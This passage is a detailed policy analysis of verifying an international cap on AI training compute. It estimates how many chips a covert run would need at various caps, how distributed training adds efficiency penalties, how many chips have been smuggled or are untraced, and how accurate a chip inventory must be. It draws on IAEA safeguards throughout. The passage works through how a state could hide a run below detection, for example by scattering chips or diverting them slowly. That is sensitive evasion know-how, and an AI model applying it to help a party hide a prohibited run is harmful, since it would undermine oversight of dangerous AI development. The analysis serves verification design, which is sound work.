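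Epoch AI reads the same study as showing a penalty of about 1.5 for eight copies and extends the trend to a penalty of 6 for 10,000, which amounts to assuming that the penalty grows as M^0.195. The starting point looks a little high for large models, given the 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters, but the growth rate may be too low. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 copies, whereas earlier work had stopped at 16 to 20. At 128 copies, even with an improved way of averaging, a model of 178 million parameters ended with a loss 9.7 percent higher than under central training. By the conversion above, that is a penalty of about 7, while Epoch AI's trend gives 2.6. Splitting raises the loss of small models most, so a large one would probably do better, but nobody has published a test of a large model with that many copies.

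It is also unsettled how long the sites can train between averages. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate longer gaps, in tests of up to 300 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the reverse at 1,000 steps, where the gap did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeable harm to models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two results can both be right if large models stop tolerating the gap somewhere between 300 and 1,000 steps.

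### From simulation to real distances

Charles and colleagues measured quality but did not place their copies at distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google, tested quality and, separately, speed across distant sites. The most heavily trained model in its quality tests had 5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Eight copies averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 for central training, and the two were level on image tasks. In the speed test, a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often supply. The eight copies ran at about the same speed as they did in one building.

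Lidin and colleagues trained at a much larger scale and over much worse links. Their 72-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the draft agreement's cap. Participants needed at least eight B200s each and could join or leave at will, and on average about 17 contributed to each round. In tests with 20 participants, each limited to download speeds of 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of 110, the chips computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

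The published batch size allows a rough check on output per chip. If every participant had the minimum of eight B200s, each chip did about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP per year, more than Reflection got from each GB300 in a single data center. The project accepted at most 20 contributions a round and screened out poor ones, so it left many machines' work out of the average. Counting those machines lowers the figure to 1.1 × 10^22. At these rates, a run at the cap would take 63 to 91 B200-years. That is roughly 145 to 210 H100-equivalent years, compared with 80 by the standard formula. Scattering the chips explains only part of the difference, since Beam fell even further short of the formula at a single site.

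The finished model's quality is harder to judge. Lidin and colleagues compared it with K2, a centrally trained model of similar size that used about 15 percent more compute. Their model scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on four. They acknowledge that the two teams used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does make a large loss of quality unlikely.

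Psyche Consilience, another model in their comparison, did far worse. This 40-billion-parameter model, also trained over the internet, used more than three times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 7B but scored lower on all seven tests. On one, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it did no better than guessing. The cause is unclear, because the tested version came from a project still under way and its data and training method differed from Meta's. Still, a run spread over the internet can evidently waste most of its compute.

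Large companies can instead build links fast enough for their sites to exchange corrections at every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a design for such a network, intended for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It would join 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber, carrying 6 million gigabits per second between neighbors. Each step would take about five seconds of computing and at most a quarter of a second of communication, so the run would last at most 5 percent longer than at one site. The model's quality would not suffer, because the sites never train separately. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

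Nobody has built that network, but companies already train models across data centers on a smaller scale. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers. The companies have not disclosed how far apart those data centers are.

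| Work | Largest scale | Sites | Link speed (gigabits per second) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 4 copies at this size | Simulated | 6% more compute for 4 copies |
| Google, quality test | 5 billion parameters, 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 copies | Simulated | 0.3 points on text tasks |
| Google, distance test | 12 billion parameters | 8 copies in 4 regions | 2 to 5 | Almost no loss of speed |
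| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion parameters, 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 17 at a time | 0.5 down, 0.11 up | 5.5% of time idle; quality close to a central model's |
| Epoch AI's plan | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 23 | 6 million | At most 5% longer, by calculation |

The largest of the actual runs used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. To reach a cap near the frontier, a violator would need a far larger run than anyone has demonstrated, but reaching a cap of 10^24 FLOP would take only twice the compute of that largest run.

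### Do small pockets of chips matter?

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the worry that training spread across many sites would make it much harder for governments to know who has the computing power for a frontier model. If many small groups of chips can work together, an inventory has to include them as well as large data centers. The opposing view is that lost efficiency and the difficulty of running so many sites make this impractical at the frontier.

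Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, and warns that such projects limit which models regulators can oversee by monitoring large data centers. But it doubts that the groups now training over the internet will assemble enough chips this decade. Their largest runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates they would need five and a half years to catch up, and Epoch AI estimates that their pace could last for three to six years. That forecast concerns companies and volunteers competing for chips in an open market. A state with a fixed stock of missing chips would not need to recruit contributors, and under a halt the frontier would not be advancing.

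In Rahman's simulations, published in May 2026, the efficiency penalty is modest for small runs but rises steeply as runs get larger and sites get smaller.

A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose a violator has only groups of 16 H100s, the most the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities, and wants to finish in a year. An ordinary run at the cap needs 80 chips, or five groups. Splitting the work across groups lowers efficiency, so the violator needs more groups, and adding them lowers efficiency a little further. If the penalty follows Epoch AI's trend of M^0.195, where M is the number of groups, the violator ends up needing seven or eight groups, with about 120 chips and a penalty of 1.5. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 500 groups before the penalty and about 2,250 after it, with 36,000 chips and a penalty of 4.5.

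Eight sites are within the range that researchers have tested, and a small team could maintain them. Nobody has trained a large model across 2,250 sites. Even with one technician for every ten sites, the project would need 225 people who could maintain the machines and keep the project secret. The two camps are largely discussing different caps. Small hidden groups of chips matter a great deal if the cap is 10^24 FLOP and much less if it is near the frontier.

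Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter across sites than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which a site can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model and little contact with the others. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect that used more than 800 machines. If an agreement counts all training stages toward the cap, a violator who relies heavily on reinforcement learning would lose less efficiency by scattering than the pretraining figures suggest.

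### Ranges for the efficiency penalty

The ranges below are this reference's judgments, based on the evidence above. The upper ends include a factor of 1.5 for an inexperienced team. An analyst who has already assumed low utilization should leave that factor out, since including it would count the same loss twice.

| Arrangement | Efficiency penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 to 1.5 | Nothing lost by splitting; the upper end comes from the avoidable losses in Reflection's first run |
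| A few large sites (2 to 8) | 1 to 2.5 | No measurable loss with two copies; 1.25 with eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters, or 1.5 by Epoch AI's reading |
| Many small sites (10 to 20) | 1.2 to 3 | Lidin and colleagues' run, with 5.5% of time idle and quality close to a central model's; Epoch AI's trend gives 1.8 for 20 copies |
| Hundreds or thousands of small sites | 3 to 10 | Extrapolation only: Epoch AI's trend gives 3 for 300 copies and 6 for 10,000; the test with 128 copies of a very small model implies 7 |

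The first three rows are based on actual runs, the largest of which came within a factor of two of the draft cap. The estimate in the last row could be much too high or much too low.

All four ranges assume that the violator wants a model as good as an ordinary run would produce. If the violator only needs to pass the cap, the penalty includes lost chip time but not the losses from averaging. For a competent team with 10 to 20 sites, that could lower the penalty to about 1.06, the figure implied by the idle time in Lidin and colleagues' run.

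## A worked estimate, its range and its common errors

The number of chips a covert run needs is

chips = target × (1 + project overhead) × efficiency penalty / (output per chip-year × run length)

with run length in years. The 1 stands for the final run itself, because project overhead is a multiple of that run.

Take a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a run that just reaches it. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization completes about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so the final run takes 8,000 chip-years. If the team spends half as much again on trial runs and failed starts (an overhead of 0.5) and splits the work among a few sites at a penalty of 1.3, the total is

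(10^26 × 1.5 × 1.3) / (1.25 × 10^22) = 15,600 chip-years

A one-year run would therefore need about 16,000 H100s.

### Three cases

A better or worse team would need very different numbers of chips.

| | Few chips | Central | Many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization and number format | 55%, with a further 1.5-fold gain from 8-bit | 40%, 16-bit | 20%, 16-bit |
| FLOP per H100 per year | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 0.62 × 10^22 |
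| Project overhead | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Efficiency penalty | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Chip-years for 10^26 FLOP | 3,900 | 16,000 | 96,000 |

In the few-chips case, a skilled team follows a complete recipe at a single site. In the many-chips case, an inexperienced team works across about 300 small sites. The penalty of 3 covers only the spread across sites, since the low utilization already accounts for the team's inexperience. The total could exceed 96,000. If this team also spent as much on other R&D, relative to its final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about 500,000 chip-years.

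The next table extends the three cases to other run lengths and to caps across the range in existing proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that name a strict limit: the draft agreement at 10^24 FLOP, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both at 10^27. The last column gives the power for the computing equipment in the central case.

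| Cap (FLOP) | Run length | Few chips | Central | Many chips | Central power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 months | 160 | 620 | 3,800 | 0.9 |
| | 1 year | 39 | 160 | 960 | 0.2 |
| | 2 years | 20 | 78 | 480 | 0.1 |
| 10^25 | 3 months | 1,600 | 6,200 | 38,000 | 9 |
| | 1 year | 390 | 1,600 | 9,600 | 2.3 |
| | 2 years | 200 | 780 | 4,800 | 1.1 |
| 10^26 | 3 months | 16,000 | 62,000 | 380,000 | 91 |
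| | 1 year | 3,900 | 16,000 | 96,000 | 23 |
| | 2 years | 2,000 | 7,800 | 48,000 | 11 |
| 10^27 | 3 months | 160,000 | 620,000 | 3.8 million | 910 |
| | 1 year | 39,000 | 160,000 | 960,000 | 230 |
| | 2 years | 20,000 | 78,000 | 480,000 | 110 |

The rows for 10^24 and 10^27 are the least reliable, because they scale the inputs chosen for 10^26. At 10^24 the training method is public and the chips fit in one room, so a central estimate for a one-year run would be nearer 80 chips than 160. Nobody would spread 960 chips over 300 sites for a run of that size. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be twice as large as the largest known run, and a team attempting it would probably need far more experiments than the central case allows for.

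The power column assumes 1,453 watts per H100, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This includes 1,275 watts for the chip's share of a server, and the rest is its share of other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses multiply the figure by 1.1 to 1.7, so the central one-year run at 10^26 would draw 25 to 39 megawatts.

Estimating power from the chip's own rating would give less than half the right answer, since NVIDIA's H100 data sheet (2024) lists a maximum of 700 watts. As a check against a real site, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the power needs of xAI's Colossus in March 2025 at about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Newer chips draw less power for the same speed. By Epoch AI's figures, about 6,200 GB200s would match the central case's 16,000 H100s, and their computing equipment would draw 13 megawatts instead of 23.

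### Which inputs move the answer most

The starting point is the estimate of 16,000 chips for a one-year run at 10^26 FLOP. Changing one input at a time, with the others held at their central values, shows where better evidence would help.

| Input changed | Values tried | Chips needed | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | 2 years to 3 months | 7,800 to 62,000 | 8 |
| Output per chip-year | 2.6 × 10^22 to 0.62 × 10^22 FLOP | 7,600 to 31,000 | 4 |
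| Efficiency penalty | 1 to 3 | 12,000 to 36,000 | 3 |
| Project overhead | 0 to 1 | 10,000 to 21,000 | 2 |

The formula only multiplies and divides, so the ratios in the last column would be the same whichever case the test started from. They do depend on the range of values an analyst tries for each input. Allowing a five-year run raises the ratio for run length to 20. Allowing OpenAI's overhead of 9.4 raises the ratio for overhead from 2 to 10, which would give overhead a larger effect than any input except run length. Limiting utilization to the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI calls typical of large runs lowers its ratio to 1.7.

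The estimated number of chips also rises tenfold if the verifier worries about runs at ten times the cap instead of runs at the cap. The choice of target depends on what the agreement is for and cannot be determined by measurement.

A test like this can also show which inputs don't need to be precise. When Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's computing capacity, it did not know what share of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Raising the assumed share from 20 to 80 percent lowered the estimate by only 15 percent, so a more accurate share would have improved the estimate little.

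### Which case should set the tolerance

The central case estimates how many chips a typical covert project would use, but an accounting tolerance has to be based on how few could be enough. If the parties tolerate a gap of just under 16,000 chips because a typical team needs 16,000, a better than typical team can finish a run with the chips in that gap.

Nuclear inspectors take the same view, since the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity allows only for "unavoidable losses" in processing. By that rule, an estimate for chips should include a loss only if the violator cannot avoid it.

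A violator would not need to scatter its chips for a one-year run at 10^26 FLOP. With cooling, the 3,900 H100s would draw 6 to 10 megawatts, which is below the size at which satellite searches become reliable. The violator could therefore keep them in one building, so the penalty for scattering should be 1. Inexperience is also avoidable if the state can recruit engineers who have trained large models.

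The case for zero overhead is weaker. Meta has described a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in detail, but a team training at 10^26 FLOP would have to go beyond the published recipes unless it had stolen one for a run that size. An overhead of 0.5 would raise the few-chips figure from 3,900 chip-years to about 5,800.

The assumed output would also be hard to reach. At the rate Meta and DeepSeek achieved, the same run would take about 9,200 chip-years. A cautious verifier should still use the higher output, but say openly that it is a guess about what a very good team could achieve.

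In the few-chips case, with a two-year run, the tolerance is about 2,000 H100-equivalents for a cap of 10^26 FLOP and about 20 for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Is such a tolerance too strict to meet?

Taking the most favorable value of every input at once can produce a figure that no inventory could meet. Twenty chips is only four more than the draft agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored, and public counts of the world's AI chips are far less precise than that. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the group found in April that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category, and it removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of its total. A national inventory built on inspections should be much more accurate than a public estimate, but this correction was 250 times the 3,900 chips that might suffice for a one-year run at 10^26 FLOP.

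The IAEA has faced a similar problem for decades. Cochran calculates that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity of plutonium in about a month without the loss being distinguishable from ordinary accounting error. If the IAEA cut the significant quantity to an eighth of its current size, as Cochran thinks it should, the state could divert one this way in about four days.

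One remedy is to replace single values with probability distributions, as Epoch AI does for chip holdings. It gives each uncertain input a range of likely values, draws many combinations and reports the spread of the results. Its estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A small version for the chip requirement needs no software. Give output, overhead and penalty the three values from the cases above, with a probability of one quarter for the few-chips value, one half for the central value and one quarter for the many-chips value. These weights are illustrative. If the inputs are independent, the 27 combinations give the following results for 10^26 FLOP:

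| Chip-years | Probability that this many or fewer would be enough |
|---|---|
| 3,900 | 2% |
| 5,800 | 8% |
| 8,000 | 19% |
| 16,000 | 53% |
| 48,000 | 95% |

The parties can now choose how much risk to accept. If they accept an 8 percent risk, the tolerance can rise from 3,900 chip-years to 5,800. Basing the tolerance on the central case would mean accepting a risk of about 50 percent.

However, treating the inputs as independent understates the risk. The violator controls the penalty by choosing how many sites to use. With the penalty fixed at 1, the chance that 3,900 chip-years would be enough rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 16. A team skilled enough to get high utilization from its chips probably also wastes little on failed experiments. If the best values of output and overhead always occur together, the chance rises further to 1 in 4.

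Using probabilities therefore relaxes the tolerance less than one might hope. Their main advantage is that they make the disagreement explicit. A weight of 25 percent is generous for an output that no large run has approached, and a negotiator who thinks so can propose 5 percent and explain why, which is better than arguing over whether a single figure is "realistic".

If the inventory still cannot meet the tolerance, the parties should admit it instead of raising the figure until the inventory passes. Cochran describes how the IAEA's advisers in 1977 set separate goals for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A chip agreement could likewise keep a strict quantity and accept, say, a 60 percent chance of detecting a gap that large.

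### Common errors

Most mistakes in this calculation change the answer by a factor of two to four, so the wrong answer still looks plausible. The table shows how each one changes the central case, where the correct answer for a one-year run is 16,000 H100s.

| Error | Effect on the answer | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Using a sparse peak speed | Falls to 7,800 | Use 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit, and halve any figure marked "with sparsity" |
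| Mixing number formats | Falls to 7,800 if 40% utilization, measured against the 16-bit peak, is applied to the 8-bit peak | Write the format beside every speed and every utilization figure |
| Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation | Falls to 7,800 if the target comes from such a count | Recalculate the target as 6ND |
| Counting one loss in both utilization and penalty | Rises to 20,000 if the factor of 1.3 enters twice | List the losses and assign each to one input |
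| Confusing chips with H100-equivalents | 16,000 GB200s, when about 6,200 would do | Name the chip model in the answer |
| Confusing chip-years with chips | Stays at 16,000 for every run length | Double the run length and see whether the answer halves |
| Assuming full capacity from the first day | 16,000, when the run needs 21,000 if installation takes three months of the year | Add up the working chips month by month |

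It is easy to use a sparse speed by accident. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit, with an asterisk for sparsity, and omits the dense 16-bit speed, which is about 989 trillion. The number 989 does appear on the sheet, but as the sparse speed for TF32, another format.

Mixed number formats cause problems even in careful work. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from 2026 production. Which end applies depends on whether one counts the newest Nvidia chips at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

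The draft agreement has a similar ambiguity. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take around a week to do 10^22 FLOP. That is correct if the chips run at their full 16-bit peak, which no training run reaches, or at 50 percent utilization in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit, the run takes 18 days.

The definition of an H100-equivalent also has two forms, one based on 16-bit speed and the other on speed multiplied by the number of bits. They give the same result for the H100 but not for the GB300, whose 4-bit speed is about six times its 16-bit speed. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by the first form and 3.8 by the second if the inspector uses 4-bit speed. The parties would have to agree on which form applies before counting chips.

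The third error arises because some software that measures a program's arithmetic counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out. Chip makers and the 6ND formula count it as two.

Double counting usually starts with a utilization figure from the wrong kind of run. A figure from a run spread over the internet already includes the time chips spend waiting for distant sites, so the penalty should cover only the loss of model quality. The penalty should cover all of the covert run's additional losses only if the figure comes from an ordinary run at one site. An analyst can also count later training stages twice by including them in both the target and the overhead.

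Assuming full capacity from the first day makes the estimate too low if the chips still have to be installed, but that is the safer error when setting a tolerance for missing chips. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between about six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation. With a six-month delay, a violator with a one-year window would have only six months for training and would need twice as many chips. Chips that were already running when the agreement took effect, or that never left a declared site, need no installation, so an inspector should allow for a delay only after establishing where the missing chips were.

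The first three errors all produce 7,800, so a reviewer can't tell from the answer alone which one an analyst has made. Two of them together produce 3,900, the same figure as the few-chips case, so a reviewer could mistake a central estimate containing two errors for a correct cautious one. A quick test is to run the calculation on Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with no overhead and a penalty of 1. The central output should give about 3,000 chip-years, close to the 3,500 that Meta used. If a spreadsheet returns 1,500, one of the factors of two is wrong.

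## Comparing the requirement with the chips that could go missing

A skilled team with two years could reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP with about 2,000 H100-equivalents, and the central estimate for a one-year run is about 16,000. Public estimates of how many chips have already gone missing are far higher.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought in many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two separate estimates.

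One estimate is based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, with two cases accounting for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI scales this number up to include undetected smuggling. Its central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling has come to light, which would put the total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. After discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, the median is about 530,000.

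The other estimate starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, and the median is 700,000 chips. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone but adds no evidence. The biggest unknown is still the share of smuggling that nobody detects.

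Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its market estimate. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that large-scale smuggling was to be expected, since American chips outperform the legal alternatives and earlier technology smuggling rarely led to penalties.

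Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but Chinese authorities may know where they are, and China could declare them under an agreement. The estimate therefore shows how many chips can be smuggled while officials are trying to stop it, not how many are in secret facilities.

Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. Nobody has publicly established where those chips are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

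### Chips without a known owner and chips a state could divert

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the world's total stock, which is 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data (probably measured in H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit). Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million". This estimate is a judgment, and they give no range for it.

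A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has publicly identified facilities housing only 15 percent of the stock, although it looked only for large ones. The untraced million probably includes many of the smuggled chips, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree to place nearly all AI chips in facilities that both can audit. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the group's median is 1.5 million. These forecasts leave out the chance that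 someone discovers the chips later.

| Estimate | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range | FLOP in one year, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 8.3 × 10^27 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: no known owner | About 1 million | Not given | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| AI Futures Project: hidden by a prepared state | 1.5 million | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 1.9 × 10^28 |

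The last column assumes 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per chip-year, the ordinary rate for an H100. At that rate, a million H100-equivalents working for a year would exceed every cap in the existing proposals: 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 12,500, 10^25 by 1,250, 10^26 by 125 and 10^27 by 12.5. A million would be enough even with the heavy losses of an inexperienced team working across hundreds of sites, which would need about 960,000 chips for a one-year run at 10^27.

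No single violator is likely to control all of these chips, but 3,900 of them, or 0.6 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate, could suffice for a one-year run at 10^26 FLOP. One seller in China told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. An order of 200 is enough for a one-year run at 10^24 FLOP, and 2,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in two years if a very good team ran them.

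### How accurate the inventory would have to be

At ordinary commercial efficiency, a one-year run at 10^26 FLOP takes 8,000 chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 0.04 percent of them, or one in 2,500.

The stock is already larger than that. Epoch AI says its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is roughly 3 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the stock grew steadily from there to the 200 million in the Plan A scenario, it would slightly more than double each year and reach about 46 million at the end of 2026. That figure is interpolated toward a forecast, so it could be well off.

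The next table shows how accurate an inventory would need to be if the parties based the tolerance on a skilled team with two years. The tolerance would then be 20 H100-equivalents for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 2,000 for 10^26 and 20,000 for 10^27.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 1 missing in 1.1 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
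| 46 million (end of 2026, interpolated) | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 200 million (Plan A scenario, 2029) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

*Introducing Plan A* expects inspectors to miss 1.5 percent of chips, or one in 67. At the favorable end of the AI Futures Project's range, 0.1 percent of chips, or one in 1,000, would be missing. That share narrowly fails the easiest test in the table.

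The parties would therefore find the inventory easier to complete if they started early, before most of the chips existed.

Inspectors could check the declared part of an inventory by picking chips at random from the register and going to see whether each is there. If they check 33,000 and find every one, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one entry in 11,000 is false. In general, showing with that confidence that fewer than one entry in N is false takes a sample of about 3N chips. Checking 33,000 is a large but feasible job for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but for a cap of 10^24 they would have to check 3.3 million.

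Inspectors cannot find unregistered chips by sampling the register, but they could look for them by comparing two counts made by different methods. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much computing Chinese companies appear to need. A colleague who worked from supply reached nearly the same number before the two compared results, though the author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Comparing such rough counts could expose a gap of several hundred thousand chips, but not a gap of 8,000, which is only 0.3 percent of 2.8 million.

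### Chips that go missing slowly

The calculations so far treat the missing chips as a fixed group. They could also disappear a few at a time, after the agreement takes effect. If r chips go missing each year and each starts work at once, r × t of them are working after t years. Adding up their work over T years gives

chip-years = r × T² / 2

If 1,000 chips go missing each year, they can supply a total of 8,000 chip-years after four years. By then 4,000 chips are missing, half as many as a one-year run would need. The run could therefore be complete before an alarm set at 8,000 missing chips went off.

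| Chips lost each year | Years to 80 chip-years (10^24 FLOP) | Years to 3,900 (10^26, skilled team) | Years to 8,000 (10^26, ordinary efficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The time varies inversely with the square root of the loss rate, so cutting losses to a quarter only doubles it. Breakdowns don't add much time either. If 11 percent of the chips failed each year, the run in the example would take about four months longer.

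Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone. If an agreement cut that flow by 99 percent, the remaining 4,800 a year could still supply 8,000 chip-years in 22 months, provided they all went to one project.

If N₀ chips are missing at the start, they add N₀ × T chip-years to the total. If 1,000 chips are missing on the first day and another 500 go missing each year, the total also reaches 8,000 chip-years in four years. The parties should therefore keep a running total of missing chip-years rather than restart from zero at each annual count. If inspectors find a missing chip and can show that it was idle, its chip-years come off the total.

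Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking from the factory could keep losses from new production very low. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI accelerators need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, the parties could stop production. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and an updated register every 90 days. If these controls work, r stays close to zero and the chips missing on the first day are the main problem.

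### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a formal way to handle such gaps. At each plant they periodically calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result at a plant that processes liquids and powders is rarely zero, even when everything is in order, because of measurement error. Material also collects in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure.

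Inspectors therefore ask whether a shortfall is too large for measurement error to explain. If they raise an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.65 standard deviations of the expected error, a plant with nothing missing will trigger a false alarm 5 percent of the time. An actual loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm.

Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the standard deviation of its annual balance is 0.5 percent of that, or 40 kilograms. The balance would then reliably detect only losses above about 130 kilograms, some 16 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. A lower alarm level would catch smaller losses, but setting it at one standard deviation would cause a false alarm in about one year out of six, even if no plutonium were missing. To compensate, inspectors calculate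 balances more often and use seals and cameras to detect removals that the balances could miss.

At a site that holds only countable items, the IAEA expects no difference between the recorded and counted inventory, and investigates if it finds one. A chip register can work the same way. If every chip has a serial number, investigators can tell which chips are missing and start with their last known owners. A 40-kilogram shortfall in a plutonium balance gives them no such lead.

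However, innocent gaps in the records could still be large. If 6 to 11 percent of chips failed permanently each year, the high estimate from Meta's record, owners of 22 million H100-equivalents would discard between 1.3 and 2.4 million of them annually. If just 1 percent of those were scrapped without paperwork, 13,000 to 24,000 would go missing from the records each year, more than enough to hide the 8,000 needed for a run. The draft agreement deals with this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

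Engineers can also estimate the distribution of measurement errors at a plant, and they use it to calculate the false alarm rate. Nobody has comparable data on lost invoices, mislabeled shipments and unreported scrap. The parties could collect some by running a trial inventory of a few thousand chips and counting how many they fail to find.

Even with good data, the treaty's parties would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

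Daley adds that opponents of an agreement can present any remaining gap as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Asking for more access may not remove the doubt, because a rival can also learn from a detailed record of chips and their use how much computing a state can mobilize and where. This gives the inspected state a reason to restrict access, which leaves more doubt.

### Registering small clusters

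The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement, would respond to the gap by making the inventory as complete as possible. Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for bringing every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time for the smallest cluster to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
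| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in its class could reach the cap, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. The timetable works only for clusters that operate alone and start no earlier than the first day. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's text, which requires a complete register within 120 days.

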